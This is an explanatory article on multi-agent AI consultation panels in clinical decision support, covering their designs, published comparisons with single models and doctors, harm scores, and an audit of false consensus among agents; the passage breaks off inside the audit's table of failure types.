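# Safety risks of AI consultation panels in clinical decision support, and what clinicians should verify

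## How AI consultation panels work and where they are used

An AI consultation panel is clinical software in which several AI agents act as medical specialists, examine the same patient's case and produce one joint recommendation for a clinician to consider. Developers model it on the multidisciplinary team meeting, which hospitals hold for patients whose illness involves more than one department. In a tumour board, for example, a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist review one patient's scans and tissue samples, debate what the findings mean and agree on a single treatment plan. The meeting pools their knowledge and lets them catch each other's mistakes, as when the radiologist points out that a newer scan contradicts the report the surgeon has been relying on.

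Developers give two main reasons for modeling AI panels on consultations among physicians. In *MDAgents*, a design presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024, Kim, Park and colleagues cite research in which the pooled diagnoses of groups of physicians were more accurate than those of individuals, and larger groups did better. Diagnoses can be pooled without the doctors ever speaking to one another, so this is better evidence for collecting several opinions than for holding a discussion. The second reason is specific to software. In *MedAgents*, one of the earliest medical panels, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue that role-play draws out medical knowledge that a model learned in training but may not produce when a user simply asks the question.

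### The parts of a panel

A large language model (LLM, or "the model" for short) is an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. An agent is one instance of a model that the software gives a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a literature search. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, use a stricter definition that counts a system as agentic only if it does more than answer once, for instance by working in several steps, calling on tools, keeping a memory or coordinating several roles. A panel consists of several agents that analyse the same patient and produce one joint recommendation, so it meets this definition too.

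The specialists on a panel are often the same model given different instructions. MedAgents creates a cardiologist with a sentence telling the model that it is a medical expert in cardiology. The same model also plays the nephrologist and the psychiatrist, so all three have the same gaps in knowledge.

In the synthesis step, one agent, the chair, merges the others' views into a report or a final answer. Initial votes are the agents' answers before they see one another's views, and final votes are their answers after the discussion. When it votes, an agent has access only to the text that the software has placed in its input.

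### One panel, step by step

MedAgents answers multiple-choice medical questions in five steps, illustrated here with an invented patient. She is 74 and has a bladder infection. Her kidneys filter at 28 millilitres a minute, roughly a third of the normal rate, and she takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. An old letter near the end of her record describes anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after a cephalosporin antibiotic. The question is which of four drugs to give her: nitrofurantoin, ciprofloxacin, cefalexin (a cephalosporin) or fosfomycin.

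1. **Choosing the roles.** The model sorts the case into five fields of medicine, say infectious disease, nephrology, cardiology, geriatrics and urology. It then reads the answer options and picks two fields that bear on them, say pharmacology and microbiology.

2. **Analysis.** The five agents write their analyses separately, without the answer options and without each other's work. Their instructions ask them to interpret the condition and to point out whatever is most alarming or noteworthy. The nephrology agent picks out the kidney function and the cardiology agent the warfarin. The geriatrics agent mentions the old letter in passing. The two option agents have a different starting point, because the software hands them all five analyses along with the options. They advise against nitrofurantoin, which works poorly in failing kidneys, and against ciprofloxacin, which strengthens the effect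 of warfarin.

3. **Synthesis.** A chair in the role of a medical assistant condenses everything into a report under two headings, key knowledge and total analysis. Suppose that it lists the kidneys and the warfarin, recommends cefalexin and omits the letter.

4. **Consultation.** Each specialist agent reads the report and answers yes or no: is this consistent with your opinion? An agent that votes no proposes a change, and the model rewrites the report. Here the cardiology agent objects that the report does not mention checking the patient's clotting. The rewrite adds the check, and in the next round everybody votes yes.

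5. **Decision.** A last agent receives the question, the options and the report, and replies with the letter of one option. It picks cefalexin.

A clinician using a product built this way would receive a recommendation, approved by the whole panel, for a drug that could kill the patient.

In the fourth step, agents vote on the chair's report and do not revise answers of their own, so MedAgents has no final votes in the sense defined above. Voting stops after five rounds even if the agents still disagree. If an agent objects in the fifth round, the software rewrites the report once more and bases the final answer on that version, which no agent has voted on. Tang and colleagues still call the report that reaches the last step "unanimous."

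### Where a finding can disappear

The invented case is rigged, but the published design leaves room for it. Stripped down to what the model receives at each step, the formulas of Tang and colleagues look like this (the option agents, left out here, also receive the case):

- analysis = LLM(case, specialty)
- report = LLM(all analyses)
- vote = LLM(report, specialty)
- answer = LLM(case, options, report)

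The patient's case is missing from the two middle lines. The chair writes the report from the analyses alone, and the agents who vote on it receive neither the case nor their own earlier notes. The geriatrics agent noticed the letter in step two, but nothing in its input in step four mentioned the letter. Only the deciding agent gets the case back, along with an approved report that already points to an answer.

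A finding can therefore be lost when an agent reads the case, when the software passes material from one agent to another, when the chair summarises, or when the last agent decides. Tang and colleagues' examples illustrate several of these failures. In one, the model correctly stated that postural hypotension means a fall in blood pressure of 20 mmHg within three minutes of standing, but still accepted an answer option that gave the limit as six minutes. This is a reading error, and any agent that relied on the analysis would inherit it.

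Another example concerns a 23-year-old student with monthly attacks of chest discomfort, shaking and sweating, who has begun to avoid leaving home. The question asks for the best long-term drug. Three of the five agents favoured citalopram, an antidepressant, the pulmonology agent brought up propranolol, and the psychiatry agent supported quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The chair's first report recommended citalopram with propranolol and left out quetiapine without comment, but the psychiatry agent still voted to approve it. The cardiology and neurology agents voted no, and the rewritten report recommended citalopram alone, which was the right answer. Tang and colleagues present the case as proof that a panel can correct itself, and the two objections did remove an unnecessary drug. Leaving out quetiapine was also correct, but an agent that approves a report missing its own suggestion could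 also approve one missing an allergy it had raised.

The decision step also loses information. The last agent's instructions allow it to reply only with a letter, so its answer would omit the clotting check that the cardiology agent argued for, even though the report contains it. Yao and Yu (2026) conclude more generally in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Clinical Workflows* that researchers should compare such systems by their handovers as well as by the accuracy of their answers, because evidence and accountability are visible in the handovers. An audit discussed below has measured how often panels lose findings in practice.

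### Other ways to build a panel

MDAgents decides whether to convene a panel based on the complexity of the case. A moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner, first grades the case as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single agent answers low-complexity cases, while a team discusses moderate ones. In each round of discussion, the agents choose whether to take part and whom to address, then exchange messages, and the software compares their opinions. If they disagree, the moderator reviews the conversation and writes feedback for each agent. A separate decision agent later reads the conversation and gives the answer.

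For the most complex cases, MDAgents uses a sequence of teams, each building on the earlier reports. An initial assessment team writes a report, diagnostic teams add theirs, and a final review team completes the file that the decision agent uses. This suits cases with a natural order of investigation, but an omission by the first team can persist through every later stage.

The moderator's grade thus determines whether a patient gets a panel. Kim and colleagues tested the grading on 25 exam questions, solving each one ten times at every level to see which worked best. They estimate that the moderator picked the best level about 81% of the time. The case of the woman with the bladder infection could easily be graded low. One agent would then read her entire record, so the letter could not go missing in a handover, but there would be no second agent to notice if the first skipped it.

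*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) uses three agents that run on different companies' models: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each agent first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The agents then have up to three rounds of discussion. In each round, every agent receives all the answers, explanations and confidence scores, along with sample explanations that previously led the other models to correct a mistake, and answers again. The discussion ends early if all three agree.

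No chair decides in ReConcile. The software rescales each agent's stated confidence *p* with a function *f* and adds up the results for every answer:

score of an answer = sum of *f*(*p*) over the agents that chose it

The answer with the highest score wins. If two agents choose cefalexin with rescaled weights of 0.3 each and the third chooses fosfomycin with 0.8, fosfomycin wins by 0.8 to 0.6. One confident agent can therefore outvote two hesitant ones, which works well as long as more confident answers are more likely to be correct. ReConcile is easier to review afterwards because every agent keeps its own answer, so a reviewer can compare initial and final votes.

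Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile on common sense, mathematics and logic, not on medicine, and found that the diversity of the models was critical to its success. When Kim and colleagues ran ReConcile on medical questions for comparison, they used GPT-4 for every panel member. A medical score reported for ReConcile may therefore come from a panel without the model diversity that defines the method.

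### What is in use, and what companies have only announced

On 21 October 2026 Tairex (2026), a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, launched a multi-agent system for clinical collaboration and decision support. According to EconoTimes' *Tairex Introduces AI System for Joint Review of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the system can activate agents from several specialties at once and display their evidence and disagreements on a shared screen, while doctors remain responsible for critical decisions. In the company's example, a patient has palpitations and a history of asthma. An endocrinology agent suggests a beta-blocker as an option. A respiratory agent flags that a nonselective one could narrow the airways and suggests considering a drug that acts mainly on the heart. This exchange is so far only an example from a product launch, but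 if the product works as the company says, the clinician would see the exchange and not just a merged report, which would be a real improvement on MedAgents.

Press accounts differ on whether any hospital is using the system. *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* (马, Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reported that outpatient clinics in 18 departments of Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital were trying it by July, and that more than 40 doctors used it regularly. EconoTimes noted that the company's announcement did not name a hospital or a starting date.

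A July 2026 article in the Beijing Daily (北京日报), *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”*, describes what the forty-odd doctors had on their screens. Each doctor works with a single agent, a personal "avatar", rather than a panel. The avatar follows the conversation with the patient, drafts the notes and suggests tests, diagnoses and treatments. One neurologist, Wang Ye, had used his with more than 1,400 patients. The 18 departments were probably testing the company's platform with these individual assistants, and joint review by several specialties is probably a newer layer with no announced site. Even the individual assistants were still in what the project's head, Liu Yang, called targeted testing.

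The 26 departments in the Beijing Daily's headline belong to a virtual hospital, where AI doctors practise on simulated patients. The initial plans for real wards were smaller. TechNode's *Tsinghua University launches AI driven hospital to train next gen doctors* (2025) listed pilots in general practice, ophthalmology, radiology and respiratory care. The Beijing Daily also reports that doctors accept more than 90% of an avatar's advice once the avatar has handled 200 cases with its doctor, but this rate doesn't measure whether the advice was right. The "Virtual Consultation Room" that Tairex (2026) opened in April is for training doctors and medical students on simulated cases.

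The closest thing to a panel in everyday care is a less publicised assistant that Peking University First Hospital built for patients who have chronic kidney disease alongside other illnesses. A People's Daily report reprinted by 太原新闻网, *哪些“AI医生”已上岗？* (2026), describes two parts. A rule-based engine raises alarms at critical test values and blocks unsuitable prescriptions. A second engine uses language models to simulate a consultation among specialists in kidney disease, hypertension and diabetes, and produces advice for the individual patient. Community clinics in Beijing's Xicheng district use the assistant, and the Beijing News reporter 戴 (2026), in *北京造出哪些AI医生了？*, reported that it reaches nearly 100 institutions. Combining fixed rules with the agents is a sensible precaution, because a rule that blocks cephalosporins for an allergic patient does not depend on what a chair chose to include.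 Neither account explains how the simulated specialists settle a disagreement, or whether the community doctor learns of it.

Most medical AI in Chinese hospitals is simpler than a panel. *医生决策、AI当“分身团队”，能否破局医疗资源不均* (马, Yicai, 2026) quotes an expert who says that the great majority of approved products perform one fixed task, such as finding nodules on a lung scan. *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (China Daily, 2026) describes Med-Go, a model developed by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital and also used by 46 community health centres. The hospital is building more than 40 agents around it, but these are for separate jobs, such as reviewing records, so they don't form a panel. Some of its clinicians were reluctant to use Med-Go at first because an answer could take 20 to 40 seconds. MDAgents averaged 96 seconds for a moderate case and 226 for a complex one. Newer models and hardware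 may shorten these times, but a panel will always need more steps than a single answer.

Outside China, the evidence is mostly about research systems. Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies of healthcare agents published up to October 2025 and found that most of the work involved benchmarks and controlled tests, with limited adoption in clinics. Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO, for example, come from simulated cases. Tumour boards are the setting where an AI panel would most closely imitate a human one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe a virtual board with agents for radiology, pathology, internal medicine and surgery, plus one to represent the patient's wishes and one to check for faulty reasoning. They offer it as a framework for others to build on, and they call the studies that favour agents over plain models preliminary. In China, Tsinghua University's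 own description of an AI hospital still lists on-site multidisciplinary teamwork among the services that people have to deliver face to face.

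## Whether a panel gives safer advice than a single model

A developer who says that a panel beats a single model may be making any of three claims. The first is that the panel finds the right diagnosis or exam answer more often. The second is that fewer patients would be harmed if a clinician followed the panel's advice. The third is that the discussion itself causes the improvement, so the same models would do worse if they answered just as many times without seeing each other's work.

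Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A panel that diagnoses the 74-year-old woman's bladder infection and then recommends cefalexin would get full marks on a test of diagnosis. Advice can also harm a patient by leaving out something she needs, and a multiple-choice exam cannot detect such omissions.

The claim about discussion is the hardest to test, because panels use much more computing than single answers. One panel of four models, described below, calls on a model nine times per case: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis. Extra calls can help without any discussion. Suppose that a model, asked repeatedly about one patient, picks the right one of two drugs 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine independent answers would be right about 73% of the time. (If the model picks the right drug only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that to 27%, so voting removes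 occasional slips and reinforces habitual mistakes.)

A fair test therefore gives the single model as much computation as the panel. The simplest way to do this is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer. If the panel mixes models from several companies, researchers also need a simple vote among those models without discussion, to separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of discussion. Most studies that favour panels lack these baselines. An audit of panels and a direct comparison of consultation with self-consistency, both discussed below, address this gap.

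### Panels against doctors

The best-known result for panels comes from Microsoft. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a paper on MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced the system and its test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the patient and must request everything else from a separate model, the gatekeeper, which holds the full case. The test records the final diagnosis and what the visits and tests would have cost.

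A single underlying model plays all five members of the panel, according to 字母榜 (2026), in the DoNews column *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and reorders it as findings come in.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round, preferring tests whose results would tell the leading diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the current favourite.
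- A fourth agent watches the budget. It proposes cheaper tests that give the same information, and it can veto expensive ones that add little.
- A fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions and the names of the tests for mistakes.

MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases. Generalist doctors managed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches (박, 2026, *“의사보다 낫네”…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On more ordinary cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

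These differences are large, but 박 reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The study left them out, so it doesn't compare the AI panel with the team meeting it imitates. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that results from simulated cases do not establish what would happen to patients, and Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

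Outperforming doctors also doesn't show that a panel is necessary. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which a single OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil grants that orchestration raises MAI-DxO's accuracy but thinks the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting."

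The 2025 results support him. Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed about 79% of the journal cases, while the MAI-DxO panel running on o3 diagnosed about 80%. The panel's clearest contribution in that comparison was to cut testing costs by about 70%. A more expensive version, set up for maximum accuracy, reached 85.5%. o3 alone therefore accounted for most of the panel's lead over the doctors.

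The panel's procedure may still help in particular cases. One patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C level and diagnosed scurvy. 字母榜 adds that when the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck to a first impression, the mistake Dr. Challenger is meant to catch. This mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell how often it works from a case that researchers chose as an illustration.

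### Harm, and what a reviewer adds

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) directly tested the safety of models' advice on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions for benefit and harm. A model loses points for recommending something harmful (an error of commission) and for leaving out something the patient needs (an error of omission).

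The worst of the 31 models made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, and a clinician could miss them by checking only the recommendations on the screen.

Wu and colleagues then tried adding reviewers. One model, the Advisor, answers the case, and one or two others, the Guardians, revise the advice under instructions to reduce harm. The Guardians receive the case and everything written so far, so unlike the voting agents in MedAgents, they can check the advice against the patient's case. The arrangement is closer to a second opinion than to a consultation, because the models do not debate or vote and no chair summarises their views.

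The main measure is a Safety score. For each case it adds up the errors, weighted by severity, and caps the total at the weight *w* of one severe error:

safety of a case = 1 − min(*w*, weighted sum of errors) / *w*

Three-agent chains scored 8.0 points higher than single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1). The overall score is the average over all cases, as a percentage. If, for illustration, a severe error had a weight of 10 and a moderate one had a weight of 3, a plan with two moderate errors would score 0.4 and a plan with one severe error would score 0. Since milder errors also lower the score, the gain does not mean that 8% fewer patients would be severely harmed.

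The 8.0 points probably overstate what a hospital would gain. The figure comes from comparing the five best three-agent chains with the five best single models, and Wu and colleagues identified all ten from their scores on the same 100 cases. Of the 176 setups they tested, about 145 had two or three agents and about 31 were single models, so the chains had many more chances to produce a high scorer. Even if chains were no better than single models on average, and their scores were just as spread out, the five best of 145 would beat the five best of 31 by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The advantage for three-agent chains alone would be smaller, because some of the 145 had only two agents. A second set of cases would show whether the winning chains stay ahead, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

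Other results from the same study are less vulnerable to this problem. Across all the setups, chains had 5.9 times single models' odds of scoring in the top quarter for Safety, although some of those single models were very weak. The more informative analysis compares three-agent chains with different mixes of models. Wu and colleagues scored each chain's diversity from 1 (the same model three times) to 3 (three models from three companies), and each extra point was associated with about 5 more points of Safety. All these chains make three calls, so extra computing is an unlikely explanation.

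A more likely explanation is that strong models corrected a weak one. The best chain began with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its advice, and LiSA 1.0, a system that consults a medical knowledge base before answering, revised it again. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety score of any single model, and LiSA 1.0 most often included every important step. Llama 4 Scout was the most prone to recommending things of doubtful value. Having two good models prune an overlong first draft might work well for a task where most severe errors are omissions, but that is a guess from one successful chain.

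### The average member or the best one

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a real consultation. They gave 100 cases written by ophthalmologists to three "councils" of four models each: one of flagship commercial models, one of the same companies' faster models, and one of open-source models. Each member first answered alone, giving a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the patient. The members then reviewed and ranked all four answers without being told which model had written each one. Finally, a chair model wrote the council's answer based on the case, the four answers and the reviews.

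All three councils were more accurate than their average member: 95% against 90.8% for the flagship models, 96% against 86.5% for the fast ones and 91% against 83.2% for the open-source ones. Potentially harmful answers fell by more. But a hospital that can afford all four models can also run the best one alone, and the councils compare much less favorably with that model. The table gives the share of answers that the two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, graded as potentially harmful.

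| Council | Judge | Council's answer | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Flagship | o4-mini | 19% | 33.2% | 16% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Fast | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Fast | o4-mini | 21% | 38.5% | 13% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open-source | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) |
| Open-source | o4-mini | 36% | 45% | 32% (GLM 4.7) |

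The best member did less harm than its council in five of the six rows, but the difference is statistically clear only for the fast council. By the main judge's grading, that council's answer was harmful in eight cases where GPT-5.2's own answer had been safe, and safe in one case where GPT-5.2's had been harmful. No council's accuracy differed from its best member's by more than a point.

Councils protect a hospital against a bad choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was on the same council as GPT-5.2, gave potentially harmful advice in 55% of cases, and a hospital can't know how safe its model is until somebody tests it. Misaghi and colleagues similarly think councils are most useful where cost or data rules limit a hospital to fast or open-source models, and they suspect that weaker models dilute the answers of a very strong one.

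The councils also changed the mix of errors, because they were better at removing bad advice than at adding missing advice. Answers with a harmful recommendation fell from about 17% for single models to 6% for councils, while answers with a harmful omission fell from about 24% to 13%. Omissions alone accounted for a larger share of the councils' harmful answers, at 60.4% against 44.5% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that the process favours points on which the members agree and drops others even when they matter. The chair's instructions would encourage this, because the chair is instructed to include consensus views and to resolve disagreements in favour of the higher-ranked answers.

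The harm rates are uncertain. The two judges gave the same verdict on harm in 82.4% of answers, and one found nearly twice as much harm in the flagship council's answers as the other did. The ranking of council, average member and best member is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Each council also used nine calls where a single model used one, so the improvement over the average member may have come from the discussion or from the extra computing.

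### One agent that works in steps

A smaller study includes a better baseline. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, looked at patients with several illnesses whose treatments conflict. They compared three arrangements:

- **Plain answer.** An agent in the role of a general practitioner proposes a treatment plan straight away.
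- **Single agent in steps.** The same agent sets goals for the patient, matches the current drugs to those goals, looks for conflicts, and only then writes the plan.
- **Panel.** The general practitioner goes through the same steps, then calls in specialist agents to resolve the conflicts in up to five rounds of discussion.

One of the patients, a 67-year-old woman who takes warfarin, is prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a recurrent urinary infection. This antibiotic interacts with warfarin. In the plain arrangement, none of the four models tested removed the interaction. With the single agent working in steps, all four replaced the antibiotic with nitrofurantoin, which the researchers accepted as a suitable alternative. The panels made the same change, so for this patient all of the improvement came from working through the case in steps and none from adding specialists.

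The panel did better than a single agent in one case and worse in another. A 73-year-old man needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a coronary stent, and the doctors had to decide how to protect the stent while he was off one of his blood thinners. A panel built on a small Mistral model covered 5.5 of the 6 recommended actions, compared with 3 for the single agent. For a man with atrial fibrillation, the GPT-4o panel introduced a drug interaction that the single GPT-4o agent had avoided. Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the single agent can perform as well as the team. They also tried convening the specialists at the outset, with each proposing its own list of medicines, but dropped that design because the merged lists contained redundant drugs and created more conflicts.

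Four cases are too few to show whether a panel gives safer advice than a single model, and the models tested are now about two years old. The study is still a reason to read other results with caution. If a panel outperforms a single model's plain answer, the reason may only be that the single model was given no method to follow.

In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) show that a modest gain can take a lot of computing. They tested Manus and its open-source counterpart OpenManus, general-purpose systems that plan, browse the web and run code. Neither is a consultation panel, so the results apply to how much computing elaborate agent designs use, not to discussion between specialists.

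In simulated conversations with patients, a version of OpenManus adapted for medicine diagnosed 60.3% of cases, while Llama 4, the model it runs on, diagnosed 51.4% alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and OpenManus used nearly 12 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the medical adaptation, OpenManus diagnosed 48.1%, less than Llama 4 alone. On 862 hard exam questions, OpenManus did clearly better than Llama 4, scoring 30.3% against 23.2%, but it used about a hundred times as many tokens. Llama 4 answered each question only once. A buyer would want to see how it scores when it uses as many tokens as OpenManus to answer each question dozens of times and picks the most common answer.

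### Agreement with real tumour boards

*Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind MDAgents) used records of real cancer team meetings to test several AI designs, including single agents. Agents that took specialist roles and discussed the case came closest to the human teams' decisions. This is the most direct evidence in favour of discussion, since the cases were real and difficult. However, agreement with a team is an imperfect measure of good advice, because the team can be wrong or can choose one of two equally good treatments.

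Agreement with a clinical team can also make a model's advice look better than it is. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that a team at a South Korean hospital had discussed. They gave written summaries of the cases to four single models and asked each to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further evaluation. On the first attempt, the models matched the team in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. The team had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it 72% of the time, about as often as the best model.

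Jo and colleagues submitted each case four times, in separate sessions with identical wording. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model, and 30.2% of the time for GPT-4o. The results of a study that runs a panel and a single model only once each therefore partly reflect chance. When Jo and colleagues used each model's most common answer instead of its first, agreement with the team ranged from 66.3% to 74.5%. The lowest agreement rate rose by almost 18 percentage points without a panel, although they excluded tied cases, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger.

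In 17 of the 107 cases, all four models disagreed with the team. A vote among the models could not have produced the team's choice in those cases, and a discussion would have had to reach a treatment that none of them had proposed. All four disagreed with the team more often when the team was unsure, when the tumour was in the pancreas, and when the disease had returned or was already under treatment, which are also the cases where a clinician would most want a second opinion.

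### Design features that go with a gain

Mixing different models has more support than any other panel feature. In NOHARM, diverse chains did better with the number of agents held constant, and Misaghi and colleagues cite a study of rare diseases in which teams that combined several companies' models beat teams built on one company's. GPT-5.2's record on its council suggests that the models also have to be good. A clinic choosing between a strong single model and a mixed panel that contains it should ask for both scores on the same cases. MAI-DxO's results can't come from mixing models, because one model filled all five roles. Its procedure and extra calls are more likely causes.

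An instruction to look for harm is also promising, but researchers have not isolated its effect. Every reviewer in the NOHARM chains was given one, and the published results include no chains with neutral instructions for comparison. The wording probably matters a good deal. The safest models in NOHARM fell between the most cautious and the most liberal with recommendations. Prompting models to recommend more raised the Safety score of GPT-5, which tends to recommend little, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot. A reviewer told only to remove dangerous advice could easily make the omissions worse, so it should also be told to look for what the patient needs that the plan leaves out.

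The evidence for giving agents access to medical sources is weaker. The best NOHARM chain ended with a system that consults a knowledge base, but that system was already among the best on its own. In tests by Liu and colleagues, encouraging OpenManus to use its tools raised its score from 56.5% to 60.3% on one set of simulated patients and lowered it from 28.0% to 27.5% on another.

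## False consensus, and an audit that measured it

False consensus is agreement that comes from copying, authority or summarising rather than from separate checks of the evidence. The term describes how the agents came to agree, so it can apply even when their answer is correct, and it does not apply when agents check the evidence separately but agree on a wrong answer.

The woman with the bladder infection shows how a false consensus differs from a wrong one. Originally, the agents approved cefalexin because the chair's report didn't mention her allergy and none of them checked the record, so their consensus was both false and wrong. If the chair had recommended fosfomycin for some unrelated reason and the agents had approved it without checking, the consensus would still have been false, but the patient would have been safe by luck. Now suppose her old hospital never sent the letter, and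 each agent reads the whole record, considers her kidneys and the warfarin, and recommends cefalexin. Their consensus is wrong but not false, because they checked the evidence and it was incomplete.

A test that scores only answers would pass the lucky panel and fail the careful one. But the lucky panel is more dangerous over many patients, because nothing in its procedure would catch the next allergy.

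The distinction is less clear when every agent on a panel runs on the same model. If five agents each examine an X-ray and all miss the same faint fracture because the model can't detect it, their five separate checks are worth little more than one.

### How the audit worked

Finding false consensus means reading what the agents wrote to each other. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentAudit*, posted a first version of such a study in October 2025. In the current version, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers audit six panel designs. Three of them are MedAgents, MDAgents and ReConcile. The other three work as follows:

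- In ColaCare, agents with fixed specialties analyse the case, a chair merges their views, the agents review the merged report, and a last agent decides.
- In Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), several agents debate as general medical experts until a supervisor agent judges that they agree.
- In HealthcareAgent, one doctor agent answers first, and reviewers then look for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.

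The 600 questions came from six public datasets, 100 from each. The text datasets are MedQA (the American licensing exam), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about a research abstract) and MedXpertQA (hard specialist questions with ten options). The image datasets are PathVQA (pathology pictures) and VQA-RAD and SLAKE (X-rays and scans). Each of the six panel designs answered every question four times, each time running on a different model, which made 14,400 cases. One model filled all the roles in a panel, so the audit doesn't cover panels that mix companies' models, as ReConcile's original design does.

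To build a list of failures, the researchers collected 3,600 logs of panel discussions on other questions. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them and labelled apparent failures of collaboration, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types. Two experts then independently read another 360 logs and found no failure outside the list. Their agreement about which failures had occurred was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

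Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, did the auditing. At set points in each consultation, it received the case, the relevant part of the discussion and the definition of one failure, and assessed whether that failure had occurred. It did not intervene in the discussion. It audited 12,451 of the 14,400 consultations, mainly because MDAgents gave about four-fifths of its cases to a single agent, which left no collaboration to audit.

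Six clinical experts then checked the auditor. For each type of failure, they reviewed 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had cleared, without knowing which were which. Three experts judged each step, and the majority decided.

### Accuracy against a single model

Zhu and colleagues also compared every panel with a single answer from the same model, making 144 comparisons. The panel scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70. Across all questions, the single models were right 73.7% of the time and the panels 73.3%. MAC and ColaCare did best, at 74.3% each, and HealthcareAgent did worst, at 70.2%.

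Some individual differences are larger. All six panels running on Gemini-3-Flash beat the single model on MedXpertQA, by 3 to 7 points. All six running on GPT-5.2 did worse than the single model on PubMedQA, by 5 to 10 points. In each case, the agreement among the six panels is weaker evidence than it appears, because all six are compared with the same single-model run through 100 questions. If the single model had a lucky run, every panel would look worse.

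The single model answered each question only once, so a comparison with self-consistency would probably have favoured the panels less. These results fit the earlier finding that panels improve on an average model but rarely on a good one. They also rule out the simple defence that a panel's discussion must be working because its answers are better.

### The ten failures

The table lists the failures in the order they can occur. Each percentage is a share of the cases in which the auditor could look for that failure, from 545 cases for self-contradiction to 12,451 for the two reading failures. The last column gives the number of alarms that the clinical experts upheld.

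| Stage | Failure | What it means | Cases flagged | Alarms upheld, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Unsupported finding | An agent reports something that the text or image contradicts or does not contain | 16.63% | 13 |
| Reading | Ignored input | An agent answers without using the image, or evades the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| Discussion | Wrong specialties | The roles do not fit the question or the type of data | 22.71% | 19 |
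| Discussion | Missing specialist reasoning | An agent writes what any non-specialist could have written | 42.73% | 12 |
| Discussion | Repetition of first views | An agent adds no new evidence or reasoning | 98.42% | 17 |
| Discussion | Unresolved conflict | Agents make incompatible claims about the same fact, and nobody addresses it | 9.33% | 14 |
| Synthesis | Suppressed correct minority | A wrong majority overrides an agent that was right | 5.11% | 14 |
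| Synthesis | Authority bias | The chair accepts a claim because of who made it or how expert it sounds | 28.76% | 13 |
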